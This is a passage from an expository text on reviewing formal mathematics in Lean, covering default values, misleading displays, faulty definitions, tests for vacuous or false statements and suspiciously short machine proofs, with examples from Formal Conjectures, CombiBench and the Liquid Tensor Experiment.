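The best-known defence of Lean's choice is *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*, a 2020 blog post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard. Paulson and Wayne, in *divide by zero*, both refer readers to it. Buzzard argues that `/` in Lean is a slightly different function from the mathematician's division. It agrees with ordinary division when the denominator is not zero and returns 0 otherwise. Defining such a function cannot produce a contradiction. Mathematicians require a nonzero denominator before they divide, while Lean puts that condition in the theorems about division that need it. The rule that ab/b = a requires b ≠ 0, but (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c needs no condition because both sides are 0 when c is 0. The familiar false proofs that 1 = 0 fail in Lean because they need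 a rule whose condition they cannot meet.

This defence works for proofs but not for statements, because an author can write a fraction in a statement without proving that its denominator is nonzero. The author has to supply the missing condition, or *guard*, where it matters.

| Expression | Value in Lean outside the usual domain | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| a − b in ℕ | 0 if a < b | `b ≤ a`, or convert to ℤ before subtracting |
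| a / b in ℕ | Rounded down, so 10 / 4 = 2 | `b ∣ a` and `b ≠ 0`, or convert to ℚ before dividing |
| x / y in ℝ | 0 if y = 0 | `y ≠ 0` |
| n % m in ℕ (remainder) | n if m = 0 | `m ≠ 0` |
| √x | 0 if x < 0 | `0 ≤ x` |
| log x | 0 if x = 0, and log \|x\| if x < 0 | `0 < x` |
| arcsin x | −π/2 if x < −1, and π/2 if x > 1 | `-1 ≤ x` and `x ≤ 1` |
| Derivative of f at x | 0 if f is not differentiable there | `DifferentiableAt ℝ f x` |
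| Integral of f | 0 if f is not integrable | `Integrable f` |
| Supremum of a set of reals | 0 if the set is empty or unbounded above | Nonempty and bounded above |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the logarithm is 0 for all x ≤ 0 and the arcsine is 0 for all |x| > 1. Mathlib defines both functions differently, as the table shows, but the guards are the same. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrote programs that detect missing guards.

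Even a careful reader can misread a default value, because the formula looks familiar. Boldt (2025), a newcomer who had just finished a Lean textbook, wrote in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* that he would normally conclude from a/b = 0 that a = 0. In Lean, b may be 0 instead, because Lean defines a/0 as 0. Similarly, a differentiable function on the real line whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant, but the Lean statement is false if it omits "differentiable". The function that is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise has derivative 0 away from the jump, and Lean assigns it derivative 0 at the jump as well, but it is not constant.

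A missing guard isn't always an error. Boldt also worried about Mathlib's rule for changing variables in an integral, which does not require the function to be integrable. He feared that one side might be 0 because the integral does not exist, while the other just happened to be 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the preceding theorem in the library shows that one side is integrable exactly when the other is. So if the integrals do not exist, both sides are 0 by default. Adding a guard would make the theorem less general for no benefit.

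The reader can decide which guards matter by working out what values Lean gives the roots outside their usual domain. One Lean version of a 1962 olympiad problem assumes that √(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) is greater than 1/2 and concludes that −1 ≤ x < 1 − √127/32. It includes three guards, one for each root, but two are unnecessary. If x > 3, or if the difference inside the outer root is negative, the outer root is 0 in Lean, so the main assumption fails. The guard −1 ≤ x is essential. Without it, x = −5 would satisfy the assumption but not the conclusion, because Lean evaluates √(−4) as 0.

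The Riemann hypothesis nearly needed a guard too. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which has no value at 1, but Mathlib's definition assigns it one: ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. If this value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a counterexample, and some natural Lean versions of the hypothesis would have been trivially false. Mathlib's version explicitly excludes 1, although this turned out to be unnecessary.

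### When the display misleads

Reading a statement symbol by symbol assumes that the text on the screen accurately represents the formula in the proof assistant. The kernel works on an internal expression called a term. The parser turns the user's text into a term, and the printer turns terms back into text for display. An error in either can mislead the reader even if the kernel is perfect.

In *Pollack-inconsistency*, Wiedijk (2012) named the problem after Pollack's question of what theorem a machine has checked. By Wiedijk's criterion, as Ken Kubota summarizes it on the Isabelle proof assistant's mailing list, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it has printed. Wiedijk found that HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems could fail this test. He proposed a small change to the printing code to prevent such failures.

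Lean's default display can also omit information that changes what a statement means. For example, (1 : ℚ) / 2 * 2 = 1 is a true statement about rational numbers, but Lean displays it as `1 / 2 * 2 = 1`, without the type. If a reader copies that text into a new theorem, Lean interprets the numbers as natural numbers, and the statement becomes 0 = 1. The setting `set_option pp.numericTypes true` restores the missing types. Users can also define their own notation, so a familiar symbol may have an unfamiliar meaning. Reviewers have to look for such definitions in the file and in the files it imports.

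A display can pass the test and still mislead readers. If a system printed "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", and its parser made the same swap, every printed formula would parse back to the original. Kubota thinks that full protection against a malicious user is probably possible only in less interactive systems, such as the small checker HOL Zero.

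## Checking the definitions the statement rests on

The names in a formal statement mean only what their definitions make them mean, so checking the statement involves checking every definition it depends on, directly or through other definitions, as well as its quantifiers and brackets. For example, Gromov's theorem states that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth if and only if it is virtually nilpotent (roughly, a large part of the group is close to commutative). An early Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* used the right names in the right order but was false because its definition of "polynomial growth" excluded every infinite group.

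### Finding the definitions

For Gromov's theorem, the part of the list that concerns growth is short:

```
HasPolynomialGrowth     a polynomial bounds the growth function
  GrowthFunction        how many elements words of length at most n reach
    CayleyBall          which elements those are
  Set.Finite, Subgroup.closure, ...        (Mathlib)
```

A reviewer can produce such a list by hand. The command `#print HasPolynomialGrowth` displays a definition, and the editor's "jump to definition" opens the file that contains it. The reviewer repeats this for each new name. Reading only the file with the theorem is not enough. An early build of Google DeepMind's *Gromov's theorem on groups of polynomial growth* had all three definitions on the theorem's page. A build from May 2026 shows only the theorem and one lemma there, and the lower two definitions are in a shared file, *FormalConjecturesForMathlib.Algebra.Group.GrowthFunction*.

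Tracing definitions by hand becomes impractical in advanced mathematics. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, report that the main theorem of one project depends on several thousand definitions. A program can collect them, since Lean stores each definition as a term that contains the names it uses. The program can skip the proofs, even those inside definitions, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. It will also find dependencies that the reader can't see in the text, such as the definitions Lean looks up to determine what `+` or `≤` means for a particular type.

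Commelin and Topaz wanted a tool that would identify exactly which objects a piece of formal mathematics involves. They considered their own project's blueprint a first approximation. The blueprint was an outline in ordinary mathematical language, linked to the Lean code, with a graph of dependencies.

The reviewer next separates the definitions in Mathlib from the new ones. Many people have reviewed and used Mathlib's definitions, so the reviewer mainly needs to check whether each one is the notion the author intended and how it behaves in edge cases. The reviewer needs to read new definitions in full, including anything they fill in by default. In the forum discussion that Rute started in December 2025, Joseph Myers counted over 4,000 lines in the folder where *Formal Conjectures* keeps material that Mathlib lacks. He suspected that some definitions local to single problems also belonged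 in Mathlib.

### Three definitions that went wrong

In three examples from *Formal Conjectures*, a definition was wrong because the formalizer overlooked how Lean represents something.

The first was supposed to say that all coefficients of a polynomial f with integer coefficients are odd:

```lean
-- before
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- after
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients beyond the degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the first version of the definition, which required every coefficient to be odd. Any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true, and any claim that one exists would have been false.

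Mathlib also has `f.coeffs`, the set of nonzero coefficients. Google DeepMind's *Mathoverflow 339137* uses it to define polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, where leaving out the zeros doesn't change the definition. It would have been the wrong fix here, because x² + 1 would then count as having only odd coefficients, although its coefficient of x is 0.

The definition of polynomial growth failed at a single number. A group has polynomial growth if it has a finite generating set S and fixed constants C and d such that products of at most n members of S and their inverses give at most C·n^d elements. For example, the integers have polynomial growth because with S = {1}, at most n steps reach the 2n + 1 numbers from −n to n, and 2n + 1 ≤ 3n when n is at least 1.

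```lean
-- before
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
-- after
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

The first version also required the bound to hold at n = 0, where the count is 1, for the identity element, but C·0^d is 0 unless d = 0. So d had to be 0, which makes the bound constant and the group finite. The integers are infinite and commutative, hence nilpotent, so they were a counterexample to Gromov's theorem as the Lean file stated it.

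The third error was in Erdős Problem 274, whose quantifier over groups also needed repair. The problem asks whether a group can be split into more than one coset, all of different sizes, with each element in exactly one coset. (A coset is a subgroup shifted by a fixed element.) The Lean version used a general definition, `Partition`, which requires the pieces to be independent and to combine to the whole. Sets combine by taking their union, but the pieces here were typed as subgroups, which combine into everything they generate, usually more than their union.

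The integers modulo 6 show the difference. The subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have only 0 in common, and together they generate the whole group, because 3 + 4 = 1 modulo 6. Lean therefore accepted them as a partition into pieces of sizes 2 and 3, even though they overlap at 0 and miss 1 and 5.

Two statements in the old version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 274* also use `Partition` and have the same fault. One is the Herzog–Schönheim conjecture, which says that if finitely many cosets, but more than one, partition a group, at least two of their subgroups have the same index. (The index is the number of cosets a subgroup has.) The other is the special case of finite commutative groups, which is a known result. The example modulo 6 refutes both Lean statements. Someone who found the example first might have announced a counterexample to the conjecture, but anyone who tried to prove the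 known case in Lean would have noticed that something was wrong.

The mistake was using `Partition` together with the rule for combining subgroups. Each was correct on its own, and the rule does not appear in the theorem's text. The replacement, `Group.ExactCovering`, lists the subgroups and the elements that shift them, and requires the resulting cosets to be disjoint and their union to be the whole group. No shifts of the two subgroups above can satisfy this definition, because the shifted subgroups together contain at most five of the group's six elements. Google DeepMind's *Herzog–Schönheim conjecture* now uses the same definition.

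### Test lemmas, examples and non-examples

A *test lemma* is a small proved fact showing that a definition behaves as expected in a known case. *Formal Conjectures* compares these lemmas to unit tests in programming, and asks contributors to supply some basic facts with each new definition. The collection has 2,144 test statements and 608 "API" statements, which develop the basic theory of a definition for general use. Together they make up 36.4% of the collection. Lean's `decide` tactic, which settles a claim by computation, can prove many of the tests.

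A test is evidence only if it has a proof. The project records one for about 98% of both test and API statements, leaving 35 test statements and 10 API statements without one. Supporting statements (test, API and textbook) are also unevenly spread. Problems from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences have more than four for each research statement, while the Erdős problems have fewer than one for every four research statements. This may be partly because sequences come with known values to test against, while many Erdős problems need no new definitions.

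Which tests people choose matters more than how many there are. Each of the three faulty definitions passes reasonable tests:

| Faulty definition | Tests it passes | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| All coefficients odd | x² + 1 does not qualify | x + 1 qualifies |
| Polynomial growth | Finite groups have it, and the free group on two generators does not | The integers have it |
| Partition into cosets of different sizes | A group of order 2 has none with more than one piece | The integers modulo 6 have none with more than one piece |

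Nothing satisfies the first definition, so it passes every test that checks that something does *not* qualify. Testing a definition therefore requires both examples and non-examples, including at least one example typical of what the theorem is about. Finite groups are a poor test of polynomial growth because the notion is trivial for them.

The tests also have to cover the definition that the theorem uses. The Lean file on growth has lemmas showing that the identity is always within reach, that more steps never reach fewer elements, and that a product of two elements reachable in m and n steps is reachable in m + n. One of the more useful lemmas shows that a finite S reaches only finitely many elements in n steps. Without it, a reader couldn't be sure that a size of 0 wasn't just Lean's default for an infinite set, which applies when the size has to be a natural number. But these lemmas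 are about `CayleyBall` and `GrowthFunction`, which were correct, so they could not have revealed the error in `HasPolynomialGrowth`. The file now also proves that an infinite group never satisfies the bound for all n including 0, and a comment gives this as the reason the definition leaves 0 out.

Known special cases of a conjecture can also test its definitions. *Formal Conjectures* states these cases alongside the open question where it can, and treats a disproof of an easy case as a sign that a definition may be wrong.

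A few lemmas may be enough to show what a definition means without making it practical to use. Myers distinguished these two goals, and definitions are usually expected to meet both before they are accepted into Mathlib. Proving substantial theorems about a definition tests it further, because an author who tries to prove a standard fact about a wrong definition tends to get stuck.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

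The Liquid Tensor Experiment was the most thorough public attempt to justify a set of definitions. It began on 5 December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze posted a challenge to check by computer a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved (Commelin, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2023). Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem so far, but he could not keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. A team led by Johan Commelin completed the Lean proof on 14 July 2022 (Lean community, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2022).

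The theorem concerns real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V. It says that the groups Extⁱ(ℳ_{p′}(S), V) are 0 for all i ≥ 1. The Lean version begins with the same assumptions, and its conclusion looks much the same:

```lean
∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

The resemblance proves little. Ext¹(A, B) describes the ways to build a larger object out of A and B, and it is 0 if the only way is to put them side by side. If the team had defined Ext to be 0 in every case, the theorem would have been trivial. After finishing, they joked that they might have done this by accident, then asked themselves how anyone could tell.

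Adam Topaz, who had contributed much of the algebra, described their answer in the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* (2022). The team added a folder of examples for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. A reader was supposed to go through the folder, then read the short final statement, and be reasonably confident that the challenge had been met, without reading the proofs. The folder has a file for each main ingredient, except that profinite sets and condensed groups share one:

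| Object | What it is | What the team proved about the Lean definition |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | The usual ones | They form an ordered field with least upper bounds, and any other such field matches them in exactly one way |
| Profinite sets | Spaces that are compact, Hausdorff and totally disconnected | Each has these three properties, and any space with these properties gives one |
| Condensed abelian groups | A replacement for topological groups that works better in algebra | The abstract condition in the definition is equivalent to an explicit rule for gluing local data |
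| ℳ_p(S) | A space of measures on S, with a bound on sums of p-th powers | It is isomorphic to a second version, built from continuous functionals |
| p-Banach spaces | Complete spaces with a norm for which ‖av‖ = \|a\|^p · ‖v‖ | They have the expected properties, and the sequence space ℓ^p is one |
| Ext | See above | Ext⁰ is the group of maps from A to B, Ext has its standard universal property, and Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n for n ≠ 0 |

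These results differ a good deal in strength. The one about the reals shows that the definition is correct, because it describes the real numbers completely, so any construction Mathlib uses must produce the reals. The ℓ^p example shows only that the definition of a p-Banach space includes one object it should.

Both kinds of evidence, a calculation and a universal property, support the definition of Ext. The calculation with ℤ/n, a standard first exercise, gives a group with two elements when n = 2, so Ext is not always 0. But this calculation uses ordinary abelian groups, and the theorem is about condensed ones. The universal property covers both, because the team proved it for every abelian category with enough projectives, the setting in which they defined Ext. Any two constructions with this property are isomorphic, so the property also rules out subtler errors than Ext always being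 0.

Topaz mentioned that the theorem would also be meaningless if every condensed abelian group were trivial. The examples rule this out too. They show that the condensed group made from V contains, for each profinite set S, the continuous maps from S to V. If S is a single point, these maps are just the elements of V, and ℓ^p has many elements.

Many of the examples have the one-word proof `rfl`, which works only if both sides of an equation are equal by definition. They let a reader see part of a definition without finding it in the source. The team had developed Ext for complexes, which are sequences of objects, but their test results are about `Ext'`, a version for single objects. One `rfl` example confirms that the `Ext` in the final theorem is notation for `Ext'`, so the test results apply to the theorem.

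Topaz points out that the formal version also differs from Scholze's in how it handles size. Clausen and Scholze limit the size of the profinite sets they use, to avoid problems in set theory. In this respect the Lean version is closer to a related theory of "pyknotic" objects by Clark Barwick and Peter Haine. None of the examples in the table would reveal this difference, so readers depend on the authors to report it.

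The team had used some of the same properties while writing the proof. Commelin and Topaz describe how they could introduce Ext with `sorry` in place of a definition and state the properties it should have, so that collaborators could use those properties at once. Someone then had to supply a definition with those properties. Defining Ext as 0 would have failed, because Ext⁰ has to be the group of maps from A to B, which is usually not 0.

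### What tests cannot show

Commelin and Topaz call this reasoning a "duck test": if a definition looks and behaves like the intended notion, it probably is that notion. Like Pollack, they think it is impossible to prove that a definition is the intended one. A full characterization, like the one for the real numbers, comes closest to a proof, but most definitions have no such characterization. A finite list of examples can always miss an error, such as the one at n = 0 in the definition of polynomial growth.

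Tests also depend on definitions of their own. The universal property of Ext is a statement about "δ-functors", which Mathlib did not have in 2022, so the team defined them in the project. A sceptical reader has to check that definition too. This is still progress if the new definition is easier to read than the one being tested, which Commelin and Topaz consider the main benefit of a good set of examples. Proving that two definitions are equivalent has a similar limit, because an author who misunderstands a notion may make the same mistake in both.

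In 2023, Commelin and Topaz thought that definitions rarely make a theorem true for uninteresting reasons in practice, because an honest human who writes a formal proof relies on a mental picture of the objects. *Formal Conjectures*, however, reports that most of its recent submissions were written with AI tools. If the same system writes a definition and its tests, the tests may only confirm that the definition agrees with itself, so a person has to judge whether they are the right tests.

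Topaz encouraged sceptical readers to write more examples themselves. Before reading the definition, a reviewer can list a few things that should satisfy it, a few that should not, and the smallest cases, then try to prove each expected result in Lean. The author's misunderstanding is less likely to influence a list written this way. For polynomial growth, including the integers would have been enough to expose the error.

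## Testing for contradictory hypotheses and false statements

Careful reading can still miss a fault, but a reviewer can also test a formal statement without proving the theorem. Most statements have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for all the hypotheses together and C for the conclusion. Five tests are useful:

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Derive a contradiction from H alone | The statement is vacuous | The contradiction may be hard to find |
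| Exhibit an x that satisfies H | The statement is not vacuous | Such an x may be hard to construct |
| Prove the negation | The statement is false | It may be true, or false but hard to refute |
| Check that C holds in small and degenerate cases | Only those cases are known to be fine | One bad case makes the statement false |
| Find a counterexample after removing one hypothesis | The theorem needs that hypothesis | The hypothesis may be unnecessary, or too weak to matter |

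Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses and proving the negation detect different faults, because a statement can't be both vacuous and false. A vacuous statement is true, so nobody can prove its negation. A disproof shows that some x satisfies the hypotheses H but not the conclusion C, so the hypotheses don't contradict each other.

The negation has to cover the whole statement. Negating only the conclusion gives "for every x, if H(x) then not C(x)", which is a different claim. Proving both this claim and the original would show that H never holds.

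### A minimal period that no word could have

CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, includes a problem from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Let n be a positive integer, and let W be an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose minimal period is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite nonempty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

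Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce an early Lean version with these hypotheses:

```lean
(W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ) (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

W assigns one of two letters to every integer position. The hypothesis `hW` says that shifting W by N places leaves it unchanged, and `hW'` is supposed to say that no smaller shift does. But N′ can be 0, and a shift by 0 leaves every word unchanged. No W can therefore satisfy `hW'` if N is positive, which `hN` guarantees. The contradiction takes one line to derive:

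```lean
example (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N') : False :=
  hW' 0 hN (fun z => by simp)
```

This test doesn't mention ubiquitous words, so a reviewer can run it without any idea of how to solve the problem. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same few lines also "solve" the problem in Lean. CombiBench has since corrected the statement. The repair is to exclude 0:

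```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, 0 < N' → ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The reviewer can now run the other tests by hand. For n = 1, the word …abbabbabb… has minimal period 3, which is greater than 2, so the hypotheses can hold at the same time. The conclusion also holds for this word, because ba, bb and ab all appear in it, which makes b ubiquitous.

The theorem needs the minimality condition `hW'`. Without it, the constant word …aaaa… would qualify, since it has period 3 among others, but it has no ubiquitous words because b never appears. The strict inequality in `hN` also matters. The word …abab… has minimal period exactly 2, and each letter determines the next, so no U can be followed by both a and b.

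### Contradictions that are harder to find

In another case, the contradiction takes some complex analysis to see. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a project to formalize NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. One entry gives approximate formulas for the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant, listed by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contained all of these zeros and that their *real parts* were strictly increasing.

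No such sequence exists. The imaginary parts of the zeros tend to 0 far from the origin. By a symmetry of C, if x + iy is a zero, then so is y + ix. The first quadrant therefore contains zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can be the sequence's first term.

Ordering the zeros by absolute value, as the source does, removes the contradiction between the hypotheses only if the list also includes just one zero from each pair x + iy and y + ix, for instance the one with y < x. The two zeros in a pair have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list cannot contain both.

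Language-model judges had accepted the Lean version as faithful, and only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction. Mei and Douglas then built a mechanical check for such cases. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, a proposition that Lean has no information about, and reruns the existing proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

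This part of the check requires a finished proof. Without one, the program only tests whether trivial methods such as `rfl` or `simp` prove the statement, and many correct statements have short proofs. On three other collections totaling 1,388 statements, the check raised 39 flags, 21 of them false alarms.

Better programs would find more contradictions, but no program can decide vacuity in every case. Suppose a theorem's only hypothesis is that some integers satisfy a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients. The theorem is vacuous exactly when the equation has no integer solution, so a general test for vacuity could decide whether any given equation of this kind has one. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

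A failed search for a contradiction is weak evidence that a theorem's hypotheses can hold. Suppose a theorem assumes that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. This assumption is false, but nobody could have derived a contradiction from it before the 1990s. The vacuity checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote relies on linear arithmetic and simplification, so it can refute "x < 0 and x > 0" but not a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. A reviewer also should not treat every contradiction as a fault, because a theorem's purpose may be to derive one, as when Fermat's Last Theorem is stated with a counterexample as its hypothesis.

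A failed search for a contradiction or false statement is better evidence if the searcher is capable and has a reason to find one. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a Lean formalization in geometry that took results from the literature as hypotheses. If any of these were false as formalized, the main theorems could be vacuous. The authors had an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra review the code for several hours and try to prove a stronger theorem than they thought reachable, or find a counterexample to one of the literature results.

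The paper traces one problem to a published statement that was wrong, although the Lean version matched it, and another to a mismatch between the Lean version and its source. The authors then began proving the literature results in Lean one by one. This is more work than searching for counterexamples, but once a result is proved, nobody has to assume it.

### When only trivial objects qualify

Finding one object that satisfies all the hypotheses at once rules out vacuity. Satisfying each hypothesis with a different object is not enough, since a number can be below 0 or above 0 but not both. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write and verify software, has a separate procedure for conflicts of this kind. An agent can submit a machine-checked proof that several specifications can each be met but no program meets them all.

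Even a genuine example may show very little, because the hypotheses may admit only trivial objects. Suppose someone wants to state that in a field, a² = 1 only if a is 1 or −1:

```lean
theorem field_sq_eq_one (R : Type) [CommRing R]
    (h : ∀ x : R, ∃ y, x * y = 1)
    (a : R) (ha : a ^ 2 = 1) : a = 1 ∨ a = -1
```

In a field, every *nonzero* x has an inverse, but `h` omits "nonzero". Setting x = 0 gives 0 = 1, which makes all elements of R equal. A ring with a single element still satisfies the hypotheses, so the statement is not vacuous, and no search will derive a contradiction from them. But the statement does not apply to any field, since a field has at least two elements.

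The reviewer can expose the error by trying a typical object, such as the rational numbers, which fail `h` at x = 0. Another way is to add the hypothesis 0 ≠ 1, which excludes the trivial ring, and look for a contradiction again.

An example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues has a similar problem. The source has positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and uses the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁. The Lean version has a strictly increasing sequence from a₀ to aₙ and requires aₙ = a₀. They classify these hypotheses as contradictory, which is right for n ≥ 1. But the printed statement also allows n = 0, where the sequence has only one term and both conditions hold. An attempt to derive a contradiction would fail because of this one useless case.

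Some hypotheses are so weak that every object satisfies them. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns to look for. In one, the formalizer replaces a condition from the source with `True`, so the statement lacks that condition and may well be false. In another, the definition of the central concept is `True`, so any claim that something has the property is trivial. Exhibiting an object that satisfies the hypotheses will not reveal either fault.

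In advanced mathematics, constructing even one example can take a lot of work. The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is that all spaces of a certain geometric kind belong to a known family, the Wolf spaces. According to the paper on that conjecture, constructing examples such as the Wolf spaces in Lean would show that its geometric definitions are not empty, but nobody has done this.

### What a dropped hypothesis changes

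If a condition in the source is missing from the Lean, the reviewer should work out whether the theorem needs it. In the ProofNet exercise on a linear map T out of a space V, which comes from Axler's linear algebra textbook, the omission of "finite-dimensional" is harmless. These steps produce the required subspace U for any V:

1. Choose a basis of the null space and extend it to a basis of V.
2. Let U be the space spanned by the added vectors. It meets the null space only in 0.
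3. Write any v in V as u + k, with u in U and k in the null space. Then Tv = Tu, so T maps U onto its whole range.

Step 1 uses the axiom of choice, but no step counts dimensions. An attempt to disprove the Lean statement can therefore succeed only if Lean is inconsistent.

The same omission would make a Lean version of a neighbouring exercise false. The exercise is to prove that if V is finite-dimensional and a linear map from V to itself sends only 0 to 0, then the map reaches every vector in V. Without "finite-dimensional", this fails for infinite sequences of numbers. The map that takes (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …) sends only the zero sequence to zero, but it never reaches (1, 0, 0, …). In the olympiad problem about 997 points, omitting "different" also made the formal statement false.

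Testing small cases often reveals such errors without any theory. The counterexample checker from Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries values such as the integers from −10 to 10. For formulas with real or complex numbers, Mei and Douglas translate the Lean statement into numerical calculations and compare the two sides at sample points from its domain.

Their program found a false statement in Beyond Compilation, a set of 400 graduate-level problems. The source claims that if f is holomorphic near the closed unit disk and f(0) ≠ 0, there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z in the disk,

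|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹.

For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|. The claim then requires |z| ≤ C|z|², which no constant C satisfies for all z near 0, since C would have to be at least 1/|z|. The Lean statement faithfully translated an error in the source. The language-model judges compared the two texts and accepted the pair.

In the same set, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset labels correct, and experts found a defect in every one. But the check can't evaluate some kinds of statements, including those with limits or infinite sums, and it usually passes a formula that fails only at isolated points.

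### Filtering by attempted disproof

Developers who translate informal problems into Lean in bulk can run the negation test automatically. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used it to build the *FormalMATH* collection. Of their machine translations, 92.4% compiled, and language-model judges then removed most of these as unfaithful. Automated provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement. One statement listed 6, 9 and 15 as the only numbers with a certain property, and the prover refuted it by examining n = 7.

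Disproofs removed 1.6% of all the translations, or about one in twenty of those that had passed the judges. Twelve experts at the level of olympiad medallists then reviewed the 30.1% that had survived attempted disproof. They kept 72% of these, so the final collection contains 21.7% of the original translations. The filter also missed some false statements, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues later found counterexamples to 55 statements in the published collection.

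*FaithformBench* gives each statement and its negation to a small prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with two attempts each, and records the statement as proved, refuted or inconclusive. An inconclusive result after so few attempts gives almost no information. A refutation does not prove that the translation is wrong, because some of the informal claims are themselves false. *MPS-Prover* (2025) describes trying to prove or disprove machine-translated statements as a standard step in training provers.

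*Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for false statements while it tries to prove a theorem. When one of its provers fails and classifies the statement as false, it reports a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. The system can then correct a false lemma, or return a machine-checked disproof if the target theorem is false.

With Claude Opus 5, Maestro solved 669 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. A filter using a prover this strong would probably remove more false statements than FormalMATH's filter did. It would still let through every misformalization that is true, including vacuous statements and those weaker than the intended theorem.

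## When a machine proof comes too easily

If mathematicians have worked on a problem for decades and a program proves the Lean version in minutes, the problem may have been easier than people thought, or the Lean version may be a different, easier problem. An unexpectedly quick or short proof is therefore evidence of a misformalization, though not conclusive evidence. When the formalization is wrong, the proof often shows what went wrong.

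### Finding the step that does the work

Consider the version of the theorem about largest elements in which someone has swapped "there exists" and "for all". Its proof takes one line:

```lean
theorem exists_largest' (S : Finset ℕ) (h : S.Nonempty) :
    ∀ n ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, n ≤ m :=
  fun n hn => ⟨n, hn, le_refl n⟩
```

A reviewer can start by looking for hypotheses that the proof never uses. Here, the proof never uses `h`, the hypothesis that S is not empty. Lean's editor marks most unused variables, and the reviewer can confirm this by deleting the hypothesis and compiling again. The proof also never uses the finiteness of S, which is harder to notice because finiteness is part of the type of S. The intended theorem needs both conditions, since neither the empty set nor the set of all natural numbers has a largest element. Because the proof uses neither, the formal statement must differ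 from the intended theorem.

The reviewer then finds the decisive step and asks whether it would be valid in an informal proof of the intended theorem. This proof takes m to be n, but the intended theorem requires a single m for every n in S, so m cannot depend on n. In longer proofs, the decisive step is often a single call to an automatic tactic that closes a goal whose proof takes a page in the informal source. Lean can display the goal just before the call, and the reviewer can check whether a default value, an empty set or a degenerate case made it trivial.

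Neither sign is conclusive. An unused hypothesis may be unnecessary, like "finite-dimensional" in the ProofNet exercise on linear maps, and some open problems have short proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proof found by AlphaProof Nexus, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to write Lean proofs, with Lean's error messages as feedback.

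The problem is a variant of Erdős Problem 138. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that any colouring of 1, …, N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. The question, from 1981, is whether W(k+1) − W(k) tends to infinity. The proof shows that the difference is at least k:

1. Colour the numbers below W(k) so that no k equally spaced numbers have the same colour.
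2. Add k more numbers one at a time. Colour each one red unless that completes k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, and otherwise colour it blue.
3. This fails only if some new number x would complete both a red progression, with spacing r, and a blue one, with spacing b. Each progression must already contain one of the added numbers, so r and b are less than k.
4. Going back b steps from x along the red progression leads to x − rb, and so does going back r steps along the blue one. That number would have to be both red and blue.

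The proof is easy because the question was easy. Every step of the proof makes sense to a mathematician who has never seen Lean, and the argument doesn't depend on any default value or degenerate case.

### The inequality in the prime number theorem project

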